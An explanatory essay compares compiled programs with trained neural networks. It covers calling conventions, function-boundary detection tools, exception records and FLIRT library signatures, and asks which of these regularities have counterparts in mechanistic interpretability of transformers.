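# Compiler conventions, calling conventions and library code: which have counterparts in trained neural networks

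## Compiled programs and trained networks: the comparison and its terms

Software reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its binary, the form a processor runs, usually without the source code its programmers wrote. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by identifying the mechanisms inside it. Its researchers often describe this as reverse engineering a network instead of a program. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared it to a programmer's attempt to turn a complicated binary back into readable source code. Neel Nanda began with the same analogy when the podcast AXRP asked him to define the field in 2023. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) still gives the aim as reverse engineering "the computational machinery of neural networks".

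The analogy assumes that trained networks have a mechanistic description that people can understand. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field works from the belief that such a description exists and that careful empirical work can uncover it. An ordinary program is known to have one, because a person wrote the source code and a compiler translated it into a binary by fixed rules. Those rules leave regularities in every program: functions start and end at addresses that an analyst can find, arguments are passed in agreed places, and the same library code appears in many programs. Networks come from training rather than from a compiler, except for a few that researchers deliberately compiled. The comparison's usefulness therefore depends on which of these regularities have counterparts in networks.

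### From source code to a stripped binary

A program in the language C starts as text. GCC's *Options Controlling the Kind of Output*, a page in the manual of a widely used family of compilers, divides the route from text to runnable file into four stages:

1. Preprocessing pastes in the files that the program refers to and expands its abbreviations. The output is still source code.
2. Compilation proper translates the source into assembly code, a readable listing of instructions for one kind of processor.
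3. Assembly turns each listing into machine code and stores it in an object file.
4. Linking joins the object files, usually together with library code (ready-made functions, such as string copying, that many programs include unchanged), into one executable file.

On an ordinary PC processor, a compiler can reduce the one-line function `int area(int width, int height) { return width * height; }` to three instructions: copy one number into a register (a storage slot inside the processor), multiply it by the other number, and return. The names "width" and "height" do not appear in those instructions.

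Decompilation turns a binary back into code a person can read. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) lists what makes this hard. Names, comments and most information about types are often missing from the binary or survive only in part. The compiler has turned loops and conditionals into branches, which are jumps from one address to another, and a data structure may appear only as arithmetic on memory addresses. Optimization makes decompilation harder still. *SoK* (2026), a review of source code recovery, mentions loop unrolling, the removal of dead code, and inlining, in which the compiler copies a function's body into the place that calls it. Since many different source texts can compile to the same binary, no tool can recover the original with certainty. The practical goal is readable code that does the same thing.

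Some names survive compilation in tables stored alongside the instructions. According to *SK2Decompile* (2025), a symbol table holds the names and addresses of functions and global variables, and a programmer can also ask the compiler for debugging information, which links the machine code to source lines, variable names and data structures. Stripping deletes these tables. GNU's *strip(1)* can remove all symbols or only the debugging ones. In an example from *SK2Decompile*, the decompiled text of some database code contains function names such as `deadlock_search` and `increment_cycle_stats` before stripping, so a reader can guess that the code looks for deadlocks. After stripping, the text contains `sub_FFB80` and `sub_100390` instead, which are placeholders the decompiler made from the functions' addresses.

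Stripping leaves the instructions unchanged, so the program still runs and any patterns typical of the compiler remain visible. The names may also survive elsewhere. The GNU manual describes how to produce a stripped program for distribution and a separate file of debugging information for later use. For many stripped binaries, then, someone still has the information that was removed. Researchers who build a decompiler can also compile and strip their own programs, then check the decompiler's output against what they removed.

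### From data to weights

Training a network works differently from compiling a program. Engineers choose an architecture, which fixes the number and sizes of the matrices and the order in which the computation uses them. The entries of the matrices, called weights or parameters, start as random numbers generated from a seed. The network then makes a prediction on a piece of data (for a language model, the next token), and a loss function turns the error into a number. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates which direction of small change to each weight would lower that number, and the optimizer moves each weight slightly in that direction. After a very large number of these steps, the engineers stop and keep the weights. The whole process, starting from one seed, is called a training run.

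In his essay *Software 2.0* (2017), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described training as compilation. The dataset and the architecture are the source code, and training "compiles the dataset into the binary". The comparison is right that people curate the data and sketch the architecture, and that nobody writes the weights. It also gives the network some kind of source. But a compiler is useful to a reverse engineer because it works locally. It turns a particular loop into particular instructions, and debugging information can record which. In training, every example can affect every weight, and the loss measures only how good the final predictions are, so a weight has no corresponding source line.

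In the same essay, Karpathy lists as an advantage of networks that their modules can "meld into an optimal whole". Programmers divide ordinary software into modules that communicate through public functions. If two separately trained networks have to work together, Karpathy points out, an engineer can backpropagate through both so that each adapts to the other. This improves performance but is close to the worst case for an analyst. Compilers follow published interfaces because separately compiled pieces must fit together without adapting, and networks that adapt to each other don't need a fixed interface. Karpathy also notes that a typical network does the same amount of computation on every input, with no varying execution paths. Such a network therefore lacks the branches and calls that an analyst can use to map the parts of a binary.

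### The parts of a transformer

The comparison mostly concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. This paragraph and the next three follow Elhage and colleagues, who rewrote the standard transformer equations in an equivalent form that is slower to run but easier to interpret.

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token occupies a position. The embedding, a matrix with one vector for every token in the vocabulary, supplies a starting vector at each position. Each position then carries a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream itself does no computation. At the end, another matrix, the unembedding, converts the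 last vector into a score for every possible next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. Write x_i for the stream at position i. A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, but they matter only in two products:

```
score(i, j) = x_i^T · W_QK · x_j               with W_QK = W_Q^T W_K
output(i)   = sum over j of A(i, j) · W_OV x_j   with W_OV = W_O W_V
```

A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights A(i, j), which are positive and add up to one for each i. In a language model, j runs only over position i and the positions before it. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from there and in what form it adds the copy to the stream. The two are separable, so one can hold the attention weights fixed and study what the head copies, or the reverse.

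In a standard transformer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer follows each attention layer and consists of neurons that each work at a single position. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons have to communicate through the stream with about as many neurons in later layers.

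Each attention head works in a small subspace of the residual stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the whole stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Two heads can therefore write to separate subspaces and never interact, and what a head writes remains in the stream until a later part of the model cancels it. The stream resembles memory in these ways, but its coordinates have no fixed meaning. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so entry 17 of the stream is not an address in the way that a memory location is.

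### Olah's table

The fullest statement of the analogy comes from Chris Olah, a co-author of that paper. In June 2022 Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, gave these parallels:

| Regular computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
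| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Activations are the numbers a network computes on a given input, while weights stay the same across inputs. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. Olah admitted that it is surprisingly hard to give a satisfying definition of a feature.

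Olah starts from the observation that neural networks, like most programs, have too many possible inputs for anyone to explore. Programmers can still understand a program because its code is a finite description that doesn't grow with the number of possible inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, so an analyst might read them instead of sampling the network's behaviour. To do so, the analyst has to know what the parameters act on. A weight means nothing without knowing which two things it connects, just as the statement `y = x + 5` means nothing without knowing what x and y are. A reverse engineer deals with this problem in a program by dividing memory into variables and working out what each one represents. Olah concluded that dividing activations into pieces that can be understood separately is arguably the central task of interpretability.

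The table has no row for functions, libraries or calling conventions (the rules for where arguments and return values go). Olah didn't discuss this gap directly, but near the end of the essay he explained why his group concentrates on neurons when so many people consider modularity the key. He thought a program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but he found the idea of a program whose memory didn't break down into variables with coherent meanings "terrifying". On this view, understandable features make the work possible, and modularity makes it easier. He added that good features would bring a modularity of their own, since each parameter could then be considered separately as a link between two features.

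This is a persuasive claim about what understanding requires, but it relies most on the row of the table that has turned out least secure. Olah hoped that features would often line up with single neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, much as programmers have reason to keep related information in one byte when a processor operates on bytes. He already knew of many neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Three years later, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) described how to divide a network into parts as a core open problem, and said that components such as neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to match meaningful roles.

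### What reverse engineers do first

Olah reasoned about what must be present for a program to be intelligible, but working reverse engineers talk about other things when asked how they spend their time. In December 2022 Nanda published *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes of a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Yona told Nanda, who had assumed otherwise, that the goal is rarely to recover the whole source code and that doing so would waste a great deal of time. The file may be hundreds of megabytes, and the analyst wants one function in it, so most of the skill is in finding the right place and ignoring the rest.

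Experts find the code they are looking for by recognizing motifs. Yona's example was a program that handles images. Decompressing an image takes a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is rare in other code. If the image-handling code calls a block of instructions, that is only weak evidence that the block is the decompressor. If the block is also full of floating-point multiplication, it very likely is, and the analyst can label it without reading it. Much of the surrounding code comes from the compiler or standard libraries, and the analyst has to filter it out to find the part specific to the program.

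Another of his examples shows how much this way of working depends on convention. An analyst wants to find where Photoshop checks a serial number. A wrong number produces a pop-up window, which Windows programs create by calling a system function named `MessageBoxA`. The analyst sets a breakpoint (an instruction to halt) at every such call, enters a wrong number, and sees which breakpoint fires. The call stack, the record of which function called which, then leads back to the check. Each step uses something that other people standardized: a named function, an identifiable call, and a stack with a known layout.

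Yona's main reservation about the analogy is that inputs in software usually have an easy, standard representation, whereas finding the representations in a network takes great effort. This does not really contradict Olah's argument. Reverse engineers can think mostly about functions and libraries because they get most of their variables with little effort. Interpretability researchers don't, which is a reason to put variables at the top of the list, but not a reason to think that the other items will need no work of their own.

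Nanda drew a research plan from the call: train a small model on one task, work out how it does the task, reduce the solution to a fingerprint, and scan large models for that fingerprint. He would count a match as non-rigorous evidence of what the large model is doing. The plan assumes that separately trained networks solve a task similarly enough for a fingerprint to carry over from one to another. That assumption has to be established case by case.

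Florian Magin, who had spent three years on automated reverse engineering at a research institute, commented that the notes left out the most important point, which is that manual work is feasible only because decades of tooling have automated the first passes. An analyst opens a binary in IDA, Ghidra or Binary Ninja, the main industry tools, and waits for an "auto analysis" that can take hours on a large file. The tool builds graphs of how control and data flow through the program, infers types, and assembles the results into something resembling C. The analyst starts looking for motifs only after that. Magin suspected that the later steps, which search a graph for patterns and replace each with a single larger node, might carry over to networks, and that the earlier steps would be much less useful there.

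Yona agreed that the graph was probably the critical step but questioned whether it had needed decades, since people have drawn Turing machines as graphs since the beginning of computer science. Magin answered that he meant the accumulated engineering, and that a good decompiler saves even an expert a lot of time. Both spoke as practitioners and neither offered measurements, and one admitted a personal bias towards automation. Still, their account is consistent with how compilation works. An automatic first pass can succeed on a program that nobody has seen before because the compiler produced the same patterns in earlier programs, and the tool can look for them.

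### Four questions about a regularity

It is hard to determine in general whether a network offers similar starting points for analysis, but easier for one regularity at a time. Four questions help to compare a pattern in a binary with one in a network.

A calling convention holds because somebody published a document and compiler writers follow it, since code that breaks the rule will not work with other people's code. A comparable regularity in a network might come from the architecture, which its designers chose, from the optimizer, or from the statistics of the training data. It might also be an accident of one training run.

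One test of a pattern is whether it holds across separately made systems. For software, this means programs by different authors and from different compilers. For networks, it means different seeds, then different sizes, datasets and model families. A pattern that appears in only one model can still explain that model, but a tool built around it won't be useful for others.

A regularity saves an analyst work only if recognizing a part takes less work than analysing it from scratch. In a compiled program, a tool can match a few dozen bytes against a database without running the program or understanding it. The nearest equivalent in a network is a test that needs only the weights. Running the model on many inputs takes more work, and so does ablation, which means removing or neutralizing a part to see what changes.

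An analyst who correctly identifies a library's string-copying function knows its name, its arguments and what it does on every input, without reading its instructions. Finding an attention head that copies earlier tokens on a set of test sentences shows only what the head does on those sentences. The match alone doesn't establish whether the head does something else on other text.

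## A stripped C program: function boundaries, stack frames and calling conventions

One short function can show most of the traces that a compiler's rules leave in a binary. The C function below takes three integers and has a local 64-character buffer. It calls one function to write two numbers into the buffer as text and another to compute a checksum of that text.

```
int tag(int id, int count, int base) {
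    char text[64];
    write_pair(text, id, count);
    return checksum(text) + base;
}
```

An optimizing compiler for 64-bit Linux can translate it into thirteen instructions. Once the binary is stripped, a disassembler (a program that turns machine code back into assembly) would list them roughly as follows. The numbers on the left are hexadecimal addresses. Names such as `rdi` stand for 64-bit registers, and `edi` is the lower half of `rdi`. The explanatory comments on the right are not in the binary.

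```
401140  push rbx        ; save the caller's rbx on the stack
401141  mov  ebx, edx   ; keep the third argument (base) in ebx
401143  mov  edx, esi   ; count: third argument of the next call
401145  sub  rsp, 64    ; reserve 64 bytes of stack
401149  mov  esi, edi   ; id: second argument of the next call
40114b  mov  rdi, rsp   ; address of the buffer: first argument
40114e  call 401190     ; write_pair
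401153  mov  rdi, rsp   ; address of the buffer again
401156  call 4011c0     ; checksum
40115b  add  eax, ebx   ; add base to the checksum
40115d  add  rsp, 64    ; give the 64 bytes back
401161  pop  rbx        ; restore the caller's rbx
401162  ret             ; return, with the result in eax
```

### What an analyst can infer

The stack is an area of memory that grows towards lower addresses, and `rsp` holds the address of its current end. A `call` puts the return address there and jumps to the function, and `ret` later removes that address and jumps back to it. Because the stack grows downwards, subtracting 64 from `rsp` reserves 64 bytes. These bytes, the saved `rbx` and the return address make up the function's stack frame. Before each call, the code copies `rsp` into `rdi` to pass the address of the reserved block, which suggests that the block is one buffer rather than sixteen separate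 integers. The buffer's exact size is uncertain because Linux compilers keep `rsp` at a multiple of 16 at each call, so a buffer of 50 characters could lead to the same subtraction.

The function reads `edi`, `esi` and `edx` before writing to them. On Linux these registers carry the first three integer arguments, so the function has at least three arguments, and its use of the registers' lower halves suggests they are 32-bit integers. If the function ignored a fourth argument, the analyst could find it only by checking what the callers put in the fourth register.

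Another part of the convention explains the first and last few instructions, called the prologue and epilogue. A called function may overwrite `edx` but must return with `rbx` unchanged. `tag` still needs the value of `base` after both calls, so it moves that value into `ebx`, where it is preserved. `tag` must also preserve `rbx` for its own caller, so it saves the register at the start and restores it at the end.

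The return value is in `eax`. The code uses what the second call left there, so the function at `4011c0` returns a number. Nothing follows about the function at `401190`, since the code ignores anything it may have returned. The analyst can now write:

```
int sub_401140(int a1, int a2, int a3) {
    char buf[64];
    sub_401190(buf, a1, a2);
    return sub_4011c0(buf) + a3;
}
```

This is the original function without its names. The analyst recovered it without knowing what either of the called functions does.

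### The published rules

The Linux rules come from a public document, the System V application binary interface (ABI) for 64-bit x86 processors. Microsoft publishes different rules for Windows on the same processors.

| | System V (Linux) | Microsoft x64 (Windows) |
|---|---|---|
| Integer and pointer arguments | `rdi`, `rsi`, `rdx`, `rcx`, `r8`, `r9`, then the stack | `rcx`, `rdx`, `r8`, `r9`, then the stack |
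| Floating-point arguments | `xmm0` to `xmm7` | `xmm0` to `xmm3`, according to the argument's position |
| Return value (integer or pointer) | `rax` | `rax` |
| General registers a called function must preserve | `rbx`, `rbp`, `r12` to `r15` | The same, plus `rdi` and `rsi` |
| Special stack space | 128 bytes below `rsp` that a function may use without moving `rsp` | 32 bytes that the caller reserves for the called function |

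In both systems a called function must also restore `rsp`, and on Windows it must preserve the floating-point registers `xmm6` to `xmm15`.

Compiled for Windows, the function would receive `id`, `count` and `base` in `ecx`, `edx` and `r8d`. It would subtract 96 from `rsp` instead of 64, because it has to reserve 32 bytes for the functions it calls. The buffer would then start 32 bytes above `rsp`. An analyst who applied the Windows rule to the Linux listing would see a function that takes input from `rdi` and `rsi` and then overwrites both without saving them, which no ordinary Windows function may do. The file format normally shows which system a program is for.

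Both choices of registers could have been different, but programs need a fixed rule because the compiler that translates `tag` may not have the code for `write_pair`. Another team may have compiled that function years earlier, with a different compiler or from a different language. The linker fills in the address of `write_pair` but does not rewrite the instructions in either function. If the caller put `id` in one register and `write_pair` read it from another, the program would link normally but produce wrong results.

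### Finding functions once the names are gone

The listing above began at the right address, but a stripped binary has no symbol table that gives that address. An analyst or a tool has to find where a function starts before reading it. The rest of the function can then mostly be found by following its branches until they reach an exit.

A cautious method is to start at the program's entry point, disassemble forward, and treat the target of every `call` as a new function. In the example this gives `401190` and `4011c0`. It misses functions that the program calls only through an address stored in memory, and functions that nothing calls. There can be many uncalled functions, because a linker that needs one function from an object file usually includes the whole file. *A Look Back on a Function Identification Problem* (Koo, Park and Kim, 2021) examined a build of `yes`, a small utility that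 prints a string repeatedly until stopped. IDA Pro left out about half of the build's 98 functions written by programmers, because it is designed to report only code that it can reach.

Another approach is to look for typical prologues. ByteWeight, a research tool from 2014, learned them from examples. It built a tree in which each path is a sequence of bytes or instructions, and recorded at each point how likely the sequence up to that point was to begin a function. Its developers tested it on 2,200 binaries, all builds of the GNU utilities, and reported an F1 score of 98.8% for 64-bit Linux programs. F1 is 2PR/(P+R), where P is precision (the share of reported starts that are real) and R is recall (the share of real starts that the tool reports).

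Koo and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that this score would carry over to other programs. Before learning, ByteWeight replaces specific numbers and addresses in instructions with general placeholders. After this step, only 17,600 of the 146,000 functions (12.1%) in the part of the collection they examined were still distinct. Many of the utilities contain the same library code, and simple functions can also look alike by coincidence. With one of the ten groups of files as the test set, 91.4% of its functions after this step also occurred in the training set, so a tool could do well on such a test by memorizing the training set.

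The released ByteWeight model's F1 fell to 61.7% on 20 other programs compiled with GCC, 16 of them from the SPEC2017 benchmark. It scored 94.2% on builds without optimization and about 33% at the two highest optimization levels. Retraining on more varied programs from SPEC2017 raised the overall F1 to 78.0%, but optimized builds still scored below 70% because their function prologues remained hard to recognize.

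Nucleus, from 2017, finds functions by following jumps between pieces of code instead of looking for prologues. It disassembles the code from beginning to end and divides it into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with one entry and one exit. It then groups the blocks that are connected by jumps within a function. It treats the target of a direct call as a function start, and if a group has no such target, it uses the group's lowest address. Nucleus needs no training on a particular compiler, but it must distinguish jumps within a function from jumps between functions. Its F1 score was 97.0% in its developers' tests and 90.4% in the 2021 comparison.

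### Records and markers that the program needs

Many binaries contain a more dependable source of addresses. When a C++ program throws an exception, the run-time library exits one function after another until it finds code that can handle the error. To exit each function, it must find the return address and restore the registers that the function saved. Compilers therefore write a record for each function with its start address, its length, and instructions for locating its stack frame at any point. Stripping leaves these records in place because the running program may need them. On 64-bit Linux, the ABI requires them even for C programs, which have no exceptions of their own.

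The record for `tag` in the error-handling table would give a reverse engineer the function's start, `401140`, and its length, 35 bytes. It would also give the distance from `rsp` to the top of the frame, defined as the address just above the return address. That distance is 8 bytes on entry, 16 after the `push` and 80 after the subtraction. The epilogue takes it back to 16 and then 8.

Pang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Optimal Use of Exception Handling Information for Function Detection*, measured how many function starts appear in exception-handling records. They compiled 179 programs with GCC and LLVM at various optimization levels, producing 1,352 binaries, and intercepted the compilation to learn the true function starts. The records contained 1,103,832 of 1,105,278 starts, or 99.87%. Of the 1,446 missing functions, 1,330 came from hand-written assembly, where a programmer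 has to supply the record.

Following calls from the recorded addresses recovered many of the missing functions. Guesswork was less useful. An optional Ghidra heuristic that looks for functions where jumps land found 16 more real starts, but also 97,339 false ones. The open-source tool angr also scans the gaps between known functions, which found 230 more real starts but raised the number of false ones from 35,159 to 210,921.

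The records also contain errors. Pang and colleagues counted 34,772 recorded addresses that were not function starts, and all but three belonged to functions that the compiler had split into separate pieces. Their tool, FETCH, tries to rejoin these pieces. When one recorded piece jumps to another, FETCH treats the target as a different function only if the stack pointer is back at the return address, the code at the target follows the calling convention, and there is a reference to the target from outside the current function. To follow the calling convention, the code must not use a register that cannot hold an argument before giving it a value. In the example, the instruction at `40115b` would fail this check, because it adds `ebx` to `eax` and code that started there would have set neither. Rejoining pieces reduced the false starts to 2,659 but made FETCH miss 161 real functions. Only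 one other function jumped to each of these, so FETCH treated it as part of its caller.

Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET), a security feature, has since provided another clue to where functions start. When it is on, a jump or call to an address computed at run time must normally land on a marker instruction, which makes it harder for an attacker to divert a program into the middle of its own code. A compiler often cannot determine whether another file will take a function's address, so it puts a marker at the start of almost every function visible outside its file. `tag` would begin with the marker `endbr64`, before the `push`.

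*How'd Security Benefit Reverse Engineers?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examined 11.2 million functions in 8,136 binaries with this protection and found the marker at the start of about 89.3%. Most of the others were private to one source file, so only direct calls or jumps reached them. In the SPEC programs, which include C++ code, between 20% and 28% of markers were instead at the start of exception-handling code. The paper's tool, FunSeeker, which was written in 377 lines of code, discards those markers, adds the targets of direct calls, and applies a short test to jumps.

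The table gives error rates from two independent test sets, so only rows with the same test set are directly comparable. ByteWeight's row covers only the GCC builds in its test set.

| Tool | Main evidence | Tested by | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteWeight, as released | Learned prologues | Koo and colleagues | 63.2% | 60.3% |
| Nucleus | Groups of connected blocks | Koo and colleagues | 86.9% | 94.2% |
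| IDA Pro | Reachable code and private heuristics | Koo and colleagues | 99.6% | 87.9% |
| Ghidra | Calls, exception records and patterns | Koo and colleagues | 93.6% | 98.7% |
| FETCH | Exception records | Kim and colleagues | 99.2% | 89.1% |
| FunSeeker | CET markers and calls | Kim and colleagues | 99.4% | 99.8% |

FETCH's lower recall comes mainly from 32-bit programs. It found over 99% of functions in each group of 64-bit programs, but only about half of those in the 32-bit builds of the GNU utilities. For 32-bit programs, the Linux ABI does not require the records in the same way, and Clang, the LLVM project's C compiler, leaves them out for C code without exceptions.

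Koo and colleagues objected to the scoring as well as the test programs. A reimplementation of a neural network for finding functions had reached 99.99% accuracy, but the scoring counted nearly every byte as a separate decision. By that method, a detector that never reported anything would be 99.8% accurate on a file of a million bytes with 2,000 functions. The reference answers can be wrong too. One binary contained 13,380 functions that had exception records but no symbols, and the scoring treated them as Ghidra's mistakes. Correcting this raises Ghidra's F1 from 96.0% to 98.0% and lowers IDA Pro's from 93.4% to 91.3%. Part of the difference is a matter of policy, since an analyst may prefer a tool that leaves out unused code.

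Some of this criticism also applies to the later results. The GNU core utilities make up 840 of the 1,352 binaries in FETCH's own evaluation, and FunSeeker's test set includes 108 of these programs. Repetition matters less here than for ByteWeight because neither tool trains on examples, but it can still give small, similar programs too much weight in the average.

### Where the regularities fail in software

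Even a perfect list of the functions in a binary would not match the functions in its source code. The most common reason is inlining, which copies a function into its caller. In the 2021 study, GCC builds of the same 20 programs contained 193,094 functions without optimization and 104,351 at the highest optimization level, a fall of 46%. For Clang, which failed to build two of the programs, the number fell by 48%, from 92,718 to 48,429. These decreases are only a rough measure of inlining, because they include functions that the compiler removed as unused and leave out functions that it inlined in some places but also kept as separate copies.

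In `yes`, for example, fifteen small functions, such as `c_isdigit`, which tests whether a character is a digit, exist at the lowest optimization level but not at the next. More searching cannot recover their boundaries, so analysts usually read the enlarged function as it stands and name any stretch of code that performs a familiar operation.

Compilers also split functions. `AcquireImageInfo`, a function in the image processor ImageMagick, allocates memory and reports a fatal error if the allocation fails. GCC moved the error report into a separate piece, far from the rest and with its own symbol, while Clang kept the function whole. Koo and colleagues questioned whether it is wrong to count such a case as either one function or two, and for many purposes the count hardly matters. But a tool that protects every function entry requires an exact answer, and a person reading the code needs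 to know that the pieces belong together.

Two functions can share instructions. Meng and Miller, in *Binary Code Is Not Easy* (2016), give an example from the C library, which has one version of `write` for multithreaded programs and another for single-threaded ones. The single-threaded version begins a few instructions into the multithreaded one, and both use the same code from there on. A start and an end address are not enough to describe this arrangement. Dyninst, a toolkit developed by Meng and Miller's group, represents a function as the set of blocks reachable from its entry and allows a block to belong to more than one function.

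A tail call also hides a function boundary. If the last thing a function does is call another function and return its result, the compiler can emit code that removes the first function's stack frame and jumps to the second. The second function then returns directly to the original caller. The compiler cannot do this for the call from `tag` to `checksum`, because `tag` still has an addition to do after the call and its buffer has to exist while `checksum` runs.

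In the compression program bzip2, the function `BZ2_bzdopen` takes a file number and a mode, and passes them to an internal function that expects a path, a file number, a mode and a flag. In the binary, the code moves the mode from the second argument register to the third, puts 1 in the fourth, moves the file number from the first to the second, sets the first to zero, and then jumps to the internal function. That function has no symbol even before stripping, and no `call` to it appears in this code. But the rearranged registers suggest that the jump leads to a new function, because a compiler prepares a call with four arguments in the same way.

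Meng and Miller ran several tools on statically linked builds of the SPECint 2006 benchmark. Dyninst reported a median of 251 tail calls per binary and IDA Pro reported 790. They had no ground truth, but when they inspected a sample by hand, they found that many of IDA Pro's tail calls were actually jumps between distant pieces of one function. Dyninst looks for code that removes the stack frame just before the jump, and rules out a tail call if other paths within the same function lead to the target.

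Missing a function boundary sometimes does little harm. In the file server vsftpd, IDA Pro and Ghidra both merged a short clean-up function with the larger function that jumps to it. Koo and colleagues argued that someone reading the code would lose little, since the two functions work closely together.

Stack frames are less uniform than introductory examples suggest. Without optimization, a compiler would start `tag` like this:

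```
push rbp
mov  rbp, rsp
sub  rsp, 80
mov  [rbp-68], edi
mov  [rbp-72], esi
mov  [rbp-76], edx
```

Here `rbp` is a frame pointer, a fixed reference point from which the function addresses its local data. It makes functions easy to spot and their variables easy to tell apart, which helps explain why nearly every tool does well on unoptimized code. Optimizing compilers usually omit the frame pointer and use `rbp` for other data. A function that Pang and colleagues took from IDA Pro itself begins with `push rbp`, but then uses the register for an address unrelated to its stack frame. Without a frame pointer, a tool must track every change to `rsp`. The stack heights that angr and Dyninst calculated matched the exception records about 94% and 95% of the time, respectively.

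The compiler can depart from the calling convention when it has the code for both the caller and the called function. Suppose `write_pair` and `checksum` are both private to the same file, and neither they nor anything they call touches `r8`. The compiler may then keep `base` in `r8` through both calls, even though the ABI allows a called function to overwrite that register, so it no longer needs to save `rbx`. GCC can do this, and it can also remove arguments that a private function doesn't use or pass a value where the source passes an address. Link-time optimization, which postpones much of the compiler's work until all the files are together, allows the same changes for functions in different files.

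An analyst who applied the public rule to such code would assume that the calls had destroyed the value in `r8`. To find the private rule, the analyst has to check which registers the function reads and what each caller puts in them. Once the analyst has worked this out, IDA Pro lets them write a function declaration that assigns each argument to a named register, which the decompiler then uses.

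Programmers who write assembly by hand can ignore all these habits. Cryptographic libraries such as OpenSSL contain many functions written this way, and in one OpenSSL build the exception records omitted 237 functions. The neural network in the 2021 study found 696 functions that IDA Pro and Ghidra had both missed. Of these, 623 were in OpenSSL binaries, and many began with instructions that no standard prologue contains. The network also missed thousands of functions that those tools found, so its results are more useful as a list of candidates to check than as a replacement for them. If the code leaves a boundary or an argument in doubt, the analyst can run the program in a debugger, stop at the suspected entry, and look at the registers and the return address.

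### The four questions applied to compiled code

These regularities have different origins. ABI designers chose the argument registers and required the exception records, Intel designed the marker instructions, and compiler writers settled on particular prologues. This largely explains why some regularities are more reliable than others. A compiler can change its usual prologue without breaking the program, although a tool that learned the old one will fail. But if two separately compiled files use different argument registers, they will not work together.

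That pressure to conform also explains how far a convention extends. The pressure is strongest where code calls other code that its author or compiler cannot see, such as a system library, and it can disappear inside a single optimized file. A convention applies to many unrelated programs, but only within one combination of processor and operating system. Moving from Linux to Windows changes which registers the convention uses, and moving from 64-bit to 32-bit code can remove the exception records.

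Using these regularities takes little computing time. In Kim and colleagues' test, FunSeeker averaged 1.2 seconds per binary and FETCH averaged 6.0, and neither has to run the program. A person may need much longer to settle the remaining doubtful cases, but can concentrate on the few that matter for the task.

A function's start and its calling convention show the analyst where a piece of computation begins, which values enter it, where its result appears, and which registers keep their values. In ordinary compiled code, this holds for every input, including inputs nobody has tried, but it doesn't show what the computation is for. In the example, the analyst knows that `sub_4011c0` takes the address of a buffer and returns an integer, but has to read its code, or recognize it as a copy of familiar code, to learn that the integer is a checksum.

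## Recognizing library code with IDA's FLIRT signatures

IDA has recognized copies of library functions automatically since 1996, with a method called FLIRT, short for Fast Library Identification and Recognition Technology.

FLIRT is mainly useful for statically linked programs, because the linker copies the machine code of library functions into them and stripping later removes the functions' names. A dynamically linked program leaves the library in a separate file and usually keeps the names of the functions it needs so that the operating system can find them.

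### How much of a program is library code

*IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology*, a description of the method by IDA's maker, Hex-Rays, reports that a "Hello, world!" program built with a well-known but unnamed compiler contained 58 library functions and one function of its own, `main`. It also reports that library functions made up 50% of the total on average in real programs, and that a medium-sized Windows program in C++ called between 1,000 and 2,500 of them.

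These figures are about thirty years old. They come from a description of FLIRT as it worked in IDA 3.6. Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0* says that version introduced FLIRT in 1996. Hex-Rays doesn't list the programs it counted.

A more recent case suggests that library code can still make up a large share of a program. In 2024 the security company Trellix analysed qBit, malware written in Go, whose compiler puts a large runtime library into every program. Trellix's *No symbols?* reports that Ghidra found about 2,000 functions in the file and could name only the entry point. Exact signatures of the Go runtime identified 850 more, or 42%. The runtime's real share was probably higher, because the unnamed functions included runtime code that the signatures missed as well as the malware's own code. This is only one program, though, and Go programs contain more runtime code than most.

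An article published by Google Cloud gives `printf`, the C library's function for formatted output, as an example of the work FLIRT saves. Its machine code is complex, and an analyst who didn't recognize it could spend a long time working out what it does. Once IDA has named it, the analyst can probably skip it. The analyst also learns that every function that calls `printf` produces text.

### From a function to a pattern

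Suppose that `tag`, the example function from the previous section, belonged to a library. Its machine code is 35 bytes long, but some of those bytes differ between the programs that contain it. The compiler translates `tag` before the locations of `write_pair` and `checksum` are fixed, so it leaves four bytes empty in each `call` instruction for the linker to fill in. In the listing above, the linker has filled the first gap with 61, the distance in bytes from the end of that instruction to `write_pair`. In another program the distance would be different.

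Hex-Rays calls these variant bytes. They rule out the simplest method of recognition, which would be to compute one checksum for the whole function and look it up in a table. FLIRT instead stores a pattern of the function's first 32 bytes and marks the variant ones. The pattern for `tag`, with two hexadecimal digits for each byte and dots for the variant bytes, would be:

```
5389D389F24883EC4089FE4889E7E8........4889E7E8........01D84883C4
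```

The first byte, `53`, is the instruction `push rbx`. Each `E8` starts a `call`, and the four variant bytes after it hold the distance to the called function. That leaves 24 bytes to compare.

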